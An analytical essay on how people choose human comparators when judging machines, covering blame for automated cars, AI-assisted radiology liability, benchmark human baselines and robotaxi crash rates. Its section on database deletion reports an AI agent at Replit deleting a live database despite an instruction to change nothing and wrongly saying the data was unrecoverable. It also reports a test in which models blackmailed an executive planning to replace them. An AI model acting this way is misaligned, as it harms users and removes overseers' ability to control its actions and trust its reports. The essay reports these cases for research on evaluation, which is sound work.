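Sharing a car seems to matter because it leads people to compare the human directly with the machine. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people think of the machine as the better driver, so they blame a human who overrides it or supervises it poorly. The judges in their study had to compare the taxi with a pedestrian, so a high opinion of the machine could have made them expect more from it.

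This can't be the whole explanation. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* reports an experiment on cars with shared control that found the opposite of what Awad and colleagues found. Since the difference in the representative sample was so small, changes in the story or the participants might reverse it.

People can also expect too much of a human who supervises a machine. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* found that people blamed drivers for crashes they had little chance of preventing. Some of the 250 participants referred to the car's manual, which can explain why a driver should be ready to take over but doesn't show that the driver could have done so in time. Most participants had little experience to draw on, as 201 of them never or rarely drove such cars.

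Severity is a less convincing explanation. The pedestrian died in the shared-control stories by Awad and colleagues, while the pedestrian in the judges' case had a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts. But *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles* tested severity directly with 396 people and found that it made no difference to the pattern of blame across types of vehicle, although the government received more blame for severe crashes.

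The results may also depend on which alternative people imagine. The glare in the judges' case was sudden, so a human had no chance to prepare for it. In another experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich mention, the driver could have anticipated the danger, and people blamed a human more than a machine. Participants may have thought that humans are better at anticipating danger. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) also links blame to what people believe the car can do.

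An automated car can attract blame even when someone else caused the crash. Julian De Freitas and colleagues have argued that people notice the automated car more, and so think more about what it might have done differently. Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a van. Most people would probably talk about the red light if a human was driving the van, but if a computer was driving, they might ask why it didn't brake and imagine a human driver who would have. They may never check whether a real driver would have had time to brake, because they would not have asked why a human didn't.

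Automated cars also give people more parties to blame. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (2024) found that people assigned a lot of blame to others, such as the car company, when the car drove itself, but not when a human drove. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick also found that people held the mere user of an automated vehicle less to blame than a human driver, and shifted blame to others as the human became less involved. A high blame rating for "the machine" may therefore include anger at a company, which is weak evidence of how well people think a human would have driven.

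### When the machine becomes the standard

A machine's success can also make a human look careless. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

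AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a company blog post, reports that 73% of jurors held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. When the AI had missed it too, 50% did. For lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%.

Some of this difference is reasonable, because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning has ignored useful information. But the AI's success doesn't show that another radiologist would have found the bleed without help. Similarly, a radiologist who already knows the diagnosis can't show what someone who didn't know it would have seen.

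The jurors held a correct AI result against the radiologist but apparently gave the radiologist no credit when the AI missed the abnormality too. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, they were as likely to side with the radiologist in that case as when there was no AI. Yet if a correct AI result suggests that an abnormality was easy to find, a miss by the AI should suggest that it was hard to find.

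When some jurors read that the AI had a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of its alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 73% to 49%. That was about the same as when the AI had missed the bleed too. Overruling the AI looked less careless once jurors knew how often its alarms were wrong. But they were never told how many radiologists would have missed this bleed, which the AI's error rate doesn't show.

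Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which the researchers gave nearly 300 mock jurors the same brain-bleed case, where the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% if he had read the scan on his own first and looked again after the alert.

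The jurors may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care, or as evidence that the bleed was hard to see. The first explanation would fit *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, which found that judgements of blame depended heavily on how hard someone had tried to prevent the harm. Either way, a hospital could make its radiologists look less negligent by changing the order in which they work, even if they missed just as many bleeds.

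### Misjudging humans or demanding more of machines

Suppose an automated van hits a pedestrian, and a juror says it should have stopped. If she thinks 95 of 100 human drivers would have stopped, but only 60 would have, she has misjudged humans. If she knows that only 60 would have stopped and still thinks the van should have, she is demanding more of the machine. Better evidence about drivers should change her mind in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

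There are good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. We forgive people some mistakes because they get tired and can't look in every direction at once. Drivers in the Leicester workshop pointed out that an automated car has all-round vision and reacts faster. One non-driver in Stirling said automated vehicles "have to be better than human drivers" for adopting them to make sense.

Human and machine mistakes also have different causes. A person can cause a crash through a moment's inattention, but Rachlinski and Wistrich note that a machine's crash may result from decisions by engineers who failed to test it properly. Those engineers had much longer than a second or two to think. If every car in a fleet uses the same software, their mistake could recur on thousands of streets.

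Courts already demand a lot of human drivers, partly so that victims can get compensation. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, writes that because drivers in England and Wales must have insurance, the standard for finding them at fault can come close to strict liability, under which they must pay even if they weren't careless. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes an Australian law commission's 1984 observation that the fault requirement in motor accident cases had lost much of its original meaning. The "reasonable driver" in these cases may be better than most real drivers, because the court is also deciding who should pay.

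Holding machines to a higher standard than people can do harm, however, by delaying machines that already outperform people. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in a city, and automated cars would kill 80. If the city waits until automated cars would kill only 20, then 20 more people die in each year of waiting than if it had switched at once. Voters could still decide to wait, perhaps because they don't trust the companies or expect the delay to force quick improvements. But if they wrongly believe that human drivers would kill only 10 people a year, they will think that waiting saves lives. People can legitimately demand more of machines, but they need a realistic idea of human performance to decide well.

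Few of the experiments can show whether people demand more of machines than of humans or simply overestimate humans. The Leicester non-drivers' comment about hidden road signs is fairly clear evidence of demanding more, since they said they wouldn't expect the same of a human. They also believed that most drivers are not careful and competent, so they probably weren't overestimating humans in general.

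The best evidence for misjudgement is indirect. Gaskell's *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles* reports a Harvard study in which about 77% of people rated themselves better drivers than automated vehicles. Many may be overrating themselves, but some could be right, depending on the vehicle.

Participants in the study by Franklin and colleagues thought the same situations were harder for a machine than for a human, and were slightly more likely to expect a mistake from the machine. So a belief that machines were better drivers doesn't explain why participants blamed them more. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard. But participants could also have blamed the machine because they thought a human would have avoided the crash. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to know what share of human drivers participants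 expected to crash, and what share really would.

In a second experiment, Rachlinski and Wistrich found a difference that neither attitude would justify. They told another 436 judges that a taxi company had accepted full liability for hitting a pedestrian, and asked only how much she should receive for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi had driven itself and $256,000 when a human had driven it. The median was $100,000 in both cases, so the difference in averages came from unusually high and low awards.

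The pedestrian's injuries were the same, so neither how well a human would have driven nor a higher safety standard is a good reason for the larger awards. Beliefs about human drivers could still have affected the awards, because, as Rachlinski and Wistrich point out, judges may have assumed that a human would have braked at the last moment and done less harm. Other judges may have been suspicious of the technology or wanted to punish the company. Suspicion could also explain why judges assigned extra fault to self-driving taxis in the first experiment.

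Researchers could test this by showing each judge both versions of the case. In the strawberry farm experiments, seeing both versions made people less swayed by the outcome. If judges who saw both taxis still assigned more fault to the self-driving one, they would probably be applying a standard they were willing to defend.

Researchers could also tell people how real drivers had performed, much as Bernstein and colleagues told jurors about the AI's errors. They would first ask how many drivers in 100 would have avoided the crash and whether the machine was at fault. Then they would reveal the measured number and ask about fault again. People who changed their minds about fault would probably have misjudged human drivers, while those who corrected their estimate but still blamed the machine would be holding it to a higher standard than humans. The casualty figures in the British workshops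 wouldn't work for this, because a national total doesn't show how many drivers would have avoided a particular crash.

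## How reliable are assumptions about human performance in tests of AI models?

Researchers usually test a language model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and they often publish a human score beside the model's. Some of these scores are real human baselines, but others are guesses or come from people who had more help than the model. Some assumptions about human performance were too high, but software developers have also underestimated how fast they work without AI.

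### Giving people and models the same test

In 2022, the DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen re-examined a claim that people are better than language models at nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." The reader has to match "are" with "keys" and "holds" with "man", despite the nouns in between. In the earlier research, people received instructions and training, while the models saw only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less material than people had received, the models did better than the people. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have been guessing at first on the hardest sentences.

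Far stronger models have since replaced the ones he tested. The human scores in this case were real measurements, but they came from trained people, and the mistake was to compare them with the scores of unprepared models.

A 2025 dispute concerned long puzzles that models failed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain number of disks, which the researchers took as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

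A person would not necessarily have kept going. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models who welcomed the paper, accepted that many people go wrong with eight disks. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks in 0.5% to 1% of attempts. Someone who made mistakes on 0.5% of moves and never noticed them would have about a 28% chance of getting all 255 moves right (0.995²⁵⁵). With ten disks, the chance would be below 1%.

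This is probably too pessimistic for someone with real disks, who can see an illegal move and take it back. It may be closer to the truth for someone who has to write out the whole list of moves without touching a disk, as the models did.

Critics also objected to how the researchers tested the models. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models wrote a short program to solve the puzzle instead of listing the moves. They were very accurate for 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves. The models may have remembered the program, since it is a standard exercise for students. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original puzzles had no solution, and nobody would conclude much about a person's reasoning from a failure to solve those.

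The models in this dispute are now out of date, but the question about people still has no single answer. Someone who understands the method could solve the ten-disk puzzle with enough time and care. But whether most people would get through all 1,023 moves without an error depends on whether they have disks, paper or a computer.

### What does "humans solve 100%" mean?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for humans and hard for AI. In the first version, from 2019, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

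To find out how easy this was, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 people online. Most people attempted five tasks, and about ten people attempted each one. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, also give scores for two individuals who tried the hidden tasks. Depending on which figure one chooses, the human level on this test was anywhere from 48% to 99%:

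| Human comparator | Score |
|---|---|
| Average person, one attempt | 47.8% |
| Average person, up to three attempts | 64.2% |
| Average person on 40 tasks from the easier training set | 83.8% |
| Two individuals on the hidden tasks | 97% and 98% |
| At least one person in about ten | 98.8% |

The first, second and last figures come from the same 400 tasks. About a quarter of the people who started those tasks dropped out. The average after three attempts would be 56% if they had failed everything they left undone, and 69% if they had solved it all.

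In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on another hidden set of tasks. That was higher than the average person's score and lower than either of the two individuals' scores, though the tasks weren't identical. It was defensible to say that AI had passed human level or that it was still below it, depending on which people it was compared with.

For the second version, Chollet and colleagues tested harder tasks on 407 people. At least two people solved each task in the final set, but only 66% of attempts at its test grids succeeded. The designers had thrown out tasks that fewer than two people solved, so the perfect human record partly results from how they chose the tasks.

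The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the aim by playing. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "humans can solve 100% of the environments". Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and included 135 in the final sets.

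So "100%" describes the panel as a whole. It doesn't mean that the average person can solve every game, or that any one person has, since people tried only about nine games in a session. If three in ten players finished each game, the average success rate would be 30%, but the headline figure would still be 100%. It is also fairly easy to reach two successes by luck. A game that only one person in ten could finish would pass about 26% of the time.

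The foundation also left out sessions in which people rushed through the games without trying. This is sensible for measuring what people are capable of, but it makes the figures a worse guide to how a random person would perform.

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems against a different human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed it (or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even). A system's score for the level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to its own number of actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The average member of the public would score below 100%, because the baseline excludes players who gave up, people lose marks for levels they don't finish, and nobody can score more than 100% on a game.

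When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored less than 1%, so the choice of human baseline hardly mattered. It matters much more at higher scores. A system could score about 70% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the baseline, or 67% by matching the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game and failing the last. Some of the ten people who tried each game may well have done worse than either of these results.

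The same puzzle can be a different task for a person and a model, because people look at coloured grids while a model may receive a list of numbers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared people with models on a related set of puzzles, giving the models pictures or text, with and without programming tools. It also examined whether the models had found the rule the puzzle's author intended, since a model can get the right answer using a different rule.

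### How long would a person take?

METR rates AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) by their time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. The measure therefore depends on knowing how long people take. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from trial runs.

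Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, checked some time estimates from a popular coding benchmark. They paid contractors to do four repairs that annotators had expected to take under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two contractors also tried repairs estimated at one to four hours, and both finished in two to three hours. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experts may be worst at estimating the jobs that look easy.

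The annotators, however, were estimating the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while the contractors were new to it. When contractors and regular maintainers worked on the same problems in one of METR's own projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so "A competent engineer would fix this in five minutes" could be true of the maintainer and false of almost everyone else. On another problem, the contractor spent nearly six times as long and still produced work that needed changes.

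*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares METR's task times for humans to the time a new employee or freelancer would need, and warns that they probably overestimate how long the work takes someone who knows the project.

In its March analysis, METR found that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of its own best estimate of how long a typical successful person takes to do the task. If an expert says one hour, the true figure is probably between 15 minutes and four hours. Timing one person is only slightly more accurate, as 80% of single attempts were within a factor of about three. But under METR's model of these errors, the average of three successful attempts would usually be within a factor of 1.8.

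METR estimated that correcting for errors like these might reduce the 50% time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Failed attempts are another problem. Kwa and colleagues left them out of the average, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They also calculated a time horizon for the contractors themselves, which was only about 1.5 hours. One might have expected about eight, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

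That figure is probably too low, because contractors earned more by quickly abandoning a hard task and moving on, and some lacked the right expertise. But it still shows that an "eight-hour task" isn't one that a professional reliably completes in eight hours. An agent that succeeds half the time on such tasks might be doing better than the people whose times set the task lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, similarly objects that the 50% target isn't based on how often people succeed.

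Other choices about the human baseline have smaller effects, though METR (2026) thinks they could change its results by a factor of more than 1.25. Using top engineers would shorten the human times, while counting an abandoned attempt as evidence that the task takes longer would lengthen them. Tasks that take people days are the hardest to measure, and METR now calls its results above 16 hours unreliable.

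### Developers who misjudged themselves

A developer who says that AI saved an hour is making a counterfactual performance claim, that the same work would have taken them an hour longer without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested such claims. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI.

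In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had made the tasks take 19% longer. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting an average reduction of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time will believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8), which is about 50% longer than it really would have. This developer underestimates human performance, unlike the students who overestimated how much they would notice.

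The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. Like the doctors who recalled the history of steroid treatment, they were better at ranking things than at judging the size of an effect.

The slowdown was found with AI tools from early 2025, among developers who knew their projects extremely well, and its true size could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had also been in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Either result could be due to chance, but the trial probably underestimated the benefit, because 30 to 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR believes that AI now speeds such developers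 up, but it can't measure well by how much.

Workers report much larger gains. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group in the survey. Nobody timed the respondents working without AI, and such timing is becoming harder as fewer developers are willing to work without it.

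### What companies report about the humans

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from research on AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims that a model had outperformed people. They want researchers to test enough people, explain how they recruited them and which population the group represents, and match the conditions for people and models as closely as possible.

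Their review was one of the influences on STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that companies sometimes describe a model as above the human average without defining how expert the humans were. The standard requires a company to describe the people it tested and how it recruited them. The company should also report their scores, the conditions they worked in, and how their test differed from the AI's. A company without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another comparison.

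STREAM applies only to reporting, so a company could meet it by honestly describing a poor baseline. That would still be an improvement on some earlier reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three detailed company reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three.

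One of those added scores wasn't a fair comparison either. On a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to each question, while the model had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues mention this difference, which seems to affect scores considerably. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% on the easier version of the test, but 35% and 44%, respectively, on the harder one.

A mistaken human baseline can be dangerous. A company may treat a score below the expert level as a sign that a model is safe to release. If the company assumes that experts would score 80% when they would score 40%, a model that scores 60% will look safe even though it outperforms them.

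Missing details are common outside this field too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published AI results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. A reader who doesn't know how researchers tested the model can't tell whether people faced the same task.

### Would a competent engineer have deleted the database?

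In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent's messages wrongly stated that the data couldn't be restored, though Lemkin later recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

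Competent engineers have deleted live data, so the claim that none would have done this is false if it is only about the deletion. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other people's code, was working late to fix a database problem. He meant to clear the data from a secondary server but ran the command on the main one. He noticed within seconds, but by then the command had deleted most of about 300 gigabytes. Several of GitLab's backup methods were not working, and the company permanently lost about six hours of database changes.

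The claim is more plausible if it is about deleting data after an explicit instruction to change nothing. GitLab's engineer was confused about which machine he was using, and he was supposed to be making changes. He also didn't wrongly tell anyone that the data was unrecoverable. A human engineer could delete data despite such an instruction and then wrongly say it was unrecoverable, but the GitLab case gives no reason to think that many would.

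Nobody knows how many engineers in 100 would have deleted Lemkin's database. Two famous accidents can't establish a rate, because they don't show how often people and agents work on live databases without harm. If engineers destroyed live data once in 100,000 working days and agents once in 10,000, the news would include examples of both, even though agents did it ten times as often. A fair comparison would also give both the same access. Many companies wouldn't let a new employee delete a live database on the first day, so some of the difference between people and agents may come from their permissions.

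There is even less evidence about deliberate misconduct. In a 2025 test, Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive who planned to replace the model was having an affair, and many models blackmailed him in at least some runs. No published study seems to have put people in the same position, so the assumption that an ordinary employee would not resort to blackmail is untested.

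The claim may well be right. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's volunteers were badly wrong about whether they would go along with an unethical request, but an experimenter was pressing them to comply, whereas nobody had asked the models to blackmail anyone. A human version of the test would also be hard to make realistic, because volunteers who knew the company was fictional would have no job to lose and no real person to harm.

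## How should an evaluator choose the human comparator?

An evaluator, meaning anyone who has to judge an AI system's performance, should settle which decision the comparison is for before choosing a human comparator. Nobody knows how many engineers would have deleted Jason Lemkin's database, as Replit's agent did, and people might ask for different reasons. Replit had to decide what its agent should be allowed to do. A customer in Lemkin's position might want compensation. A manager might want to know whether to blame the team that gave the agent its permissions, while that team mostly wants to prevent it from happening again.

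### What the comparison is for

When the decision is whether to deploy a machine, the evaluator should compare it with the people who would do the work otherwise. If a city bans driverless taxis, its passengers will ride with ordinary taxi drivers, some of them tired, so the city should compare driverless taxis with those drivers.

An evaluator who is assigning blame should use a competent person in the same job as the comparator. Changing Lanes notes that people judge a bus driver who hits a student near a school much more severely than an average motorist, because they expect more of someone who drives for a living, and argues that robotaxis should face a similar standard. But nobody can punish software, so the blame will fall on the people who built, tested or supervised it. Knowing whether a careful driver would have braked doesn't tell us whether those people did anything wrong, so the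 evaluator has to ask whether a careful engineer would have released the software.

Deciding compensation may not require a human comparator, because under strict liability it doesn't matter how a person would have driven. If the law requires fault, the court has to decide what a reasonable person should have done.

Engineers redesigning a system can learn most from experts and from the most common mistakes. If an expert avoids serious mistakes by checking the server name before each command, the software can run that check automatically. If ordinary engineers often make the same error as the agent, the task is probably badly designed.

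### Six possible humans

| Comparator | Useful for | Data needed | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the people now doing the task | Deciding whether a machine would reduce total harm | Failures and amount of work for both, in similar conditions | Treating "better than average" as "as good as a careful person" |
| Unimpaired, attentive person | Judging the response to a danger once it is visible | Tests or recordings without drunk, tired or distracted people | Calling this person an ordinary human, or ignoring how the danger arose |
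| Careful and competent person | Approving a system, or deciding legal fault | A standard agreed beforehand, and measurements of people who meet it | Setting the standard after seeing the accident |
| Leading expert | Finding out what is possible, and redesign | Scores from named kinds of expert under stated conditions | Blaming someone for falling short of it |
| The person the system would replace | Deciding whether to use it in a particular workplace | Records of those people's work, including their hours and conditions | Substituting another group because its data are easier to get |
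| A person with the same tools | Separating skill from access, time and equipment | Trials with matching instructions, permissions and time limits | Giving one side more help and putting the result down to ability |

Two comparators that sound alike can lead to quite different conclusions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, who seem the natural comparator for a robotaxi. Those drivers are younger, more often male and work longer hours than the city's drivers as a whole, which puts them at higher risk. A robotaxi could therefore be safer than the drivers it replaces but no safer than the average driver. The match was also imperfect because Uber's drivers worked all day while the driverless cars operated more at night.

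Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes its always-attentive model driver as representing "an ideal human state for driving", so a self-driving car that performs worse than this model may still drive better than most people.

The last row is becoming harder to apply to software. Many engineers now work with AI agents, so a company may not realistically be able to hire one who doesn't. For deployment, the fair comparison may be between an agent working alone and an engineer who supervises the same agent.

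### A legal benchmark with no set method

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules don't specify how to measure this. According to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, the draft has no quantitative performance requirements, only general ones, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision.

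This was deliberate. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from the UN body that hosts the forum, records a co-chair's explanation that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

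The forum's experts have also been drafting guidance on what a "competent and careful" driver is. The wording proposed in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this driver a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Under this wording, each manufacturer should explain how it defines and applies the concept, taking account of differences between countries. It may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or a combination, and the guidance favours none of these. A behaviour-based approach would presumably list what a careful driver does in a given situation, such as slowing down beside a queue of parked cars, and check that the vehicle does the same.

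Neither the regulation nor its guidance is final. The United Nations (2026) announced on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a version of the guidance dated 13 November. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

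There is a good case for leaving the method open, since roads differ between countries and nobody has yet shown that one method works everywhere. But this lets a manufacturer try several model drivers and present the one its car beats. The two model drivers in the UN's older motorway rules brake at such different times that a company allowed to choose would clearly prefer one of them. An approval authority could reduce this problem by asking the manufacturer to state its choice in writing before the tests and to report the result under a second method too.

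Britain's Department for Transport acknowledges that consultation and research have not produced a clear definition of its "careful and competent" benchmark.

### When to use a rate

A failure rate is better than a claim about one case when the decision covers many future events and someone has counted both the failures and the opportunities to fail. One example is deciding whether a robotaxi fleet should expand. In a statement in Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, urged people to rely on data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video.

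He was responding to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%.

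The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for automated cars and human drivers. For most of this period, companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all human crashes never reach the police. So the researchers read the description of each automated car's crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted a crash in which an airbag opened. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a report unlikely. When fewer than two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They counted every "maybe" as a yes.

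The study therefore relies on its own counterfactual claim, about what people do after a crash, and its result depends heavily on that claim. The sample included 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. If the researchers had counted them all, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they judged too minor to count.

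That seems unlikely. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 such crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one. The mix of cities doesn't explain the result either, because the gap is 67% when each city's human crash rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there.

The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo's cars drove in only parts of them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although almost a quarter of the human records lacked a speed limit. Without mileage for each kind of road, we can't tell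 how much of Waymo's advantage came from easier streets. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well the cars drive.

The 68% also doesn't apply equally to every kind of crash. Waymo's total included only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist figures are compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but the human rate would predict only about 1.1 in that many miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. An overall crash rate also can't rule out that total risk fell while some of it moved from one group of people to another, a possibility Koopman and Widen (2024) warn about in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

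Even a perfectly accurate crash rate would not show what a human would have done in any one of the 64 crashes. At the average human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 203 crashes, but, as with the van, the totals don't show how many of the 64 would also have been among them. So the IIHS figure is a poor defence of the car that hit a child in Santa Monica, and citing that one crash is also a poor way to dispute the figure.

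Even the basic counts are often missing for AI agents. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that incident counts need a measure of how often the incident could have happened (exposure), and that the benchmark must also match the conditions.

### Re-running one failure

When the question is about one event, the evaluator can put other people in the same position. For example, in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) sent images from six CT scans to outside radiologists who didn't know what had happened to the patients or that there had been a lawsuit. HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* reports that the 31 radiologists disagreed with the paid expert witnesses about the scans used in the case.

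Suppose an AI agent has deleted a company's live database during a routine clean-up, and the company wants to know whether a competent engineer would have done the same. Before testing engineers on the same task, the evaluator should write down who counts as competent and what counts as the same error. For example, participants might need three years' experience running databases, and the error might be any command that would remove live data. Without these definitions, if several engineers delete the data, someone could dismiss the result by saying they weren't competent.

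The evaluator then has to recreate what the agent had at the time, including its instructions, files, tools and permissions. It is easy to reveal too much. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even jurors can see it, and they find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it. A warning on line 4,000 of a log file becomes just as obvious when an investigator highlights it, so participants should get the whole file with nothing marked.

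The test should also begin early enough to include any earlier mistake that led to the deletion. If it starts just before the deletion, it shows only whether people would run the final command. The agent may have made its real mistake an hour earlier, when it didn't check which database it was connected to. If the test starts when the agent received the task, some engineers will never reach the point where they might delete the data, and the evaluator should count them as having avoided the error. Both the overall error rate and the rate among engineers who reach that point are worth reporting. If 12 of 20 engineers reach it and three of them delete the data, the rates are 15% and 25%.

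Starting the re-run early helps with an objection Changing Lanes makes to professional standards, that two good drivers may behave quite differently near a school without either being wrong. The re-run doesn't need one correct way of doing the job, because it records how many approaches competent people took and how each turned out.

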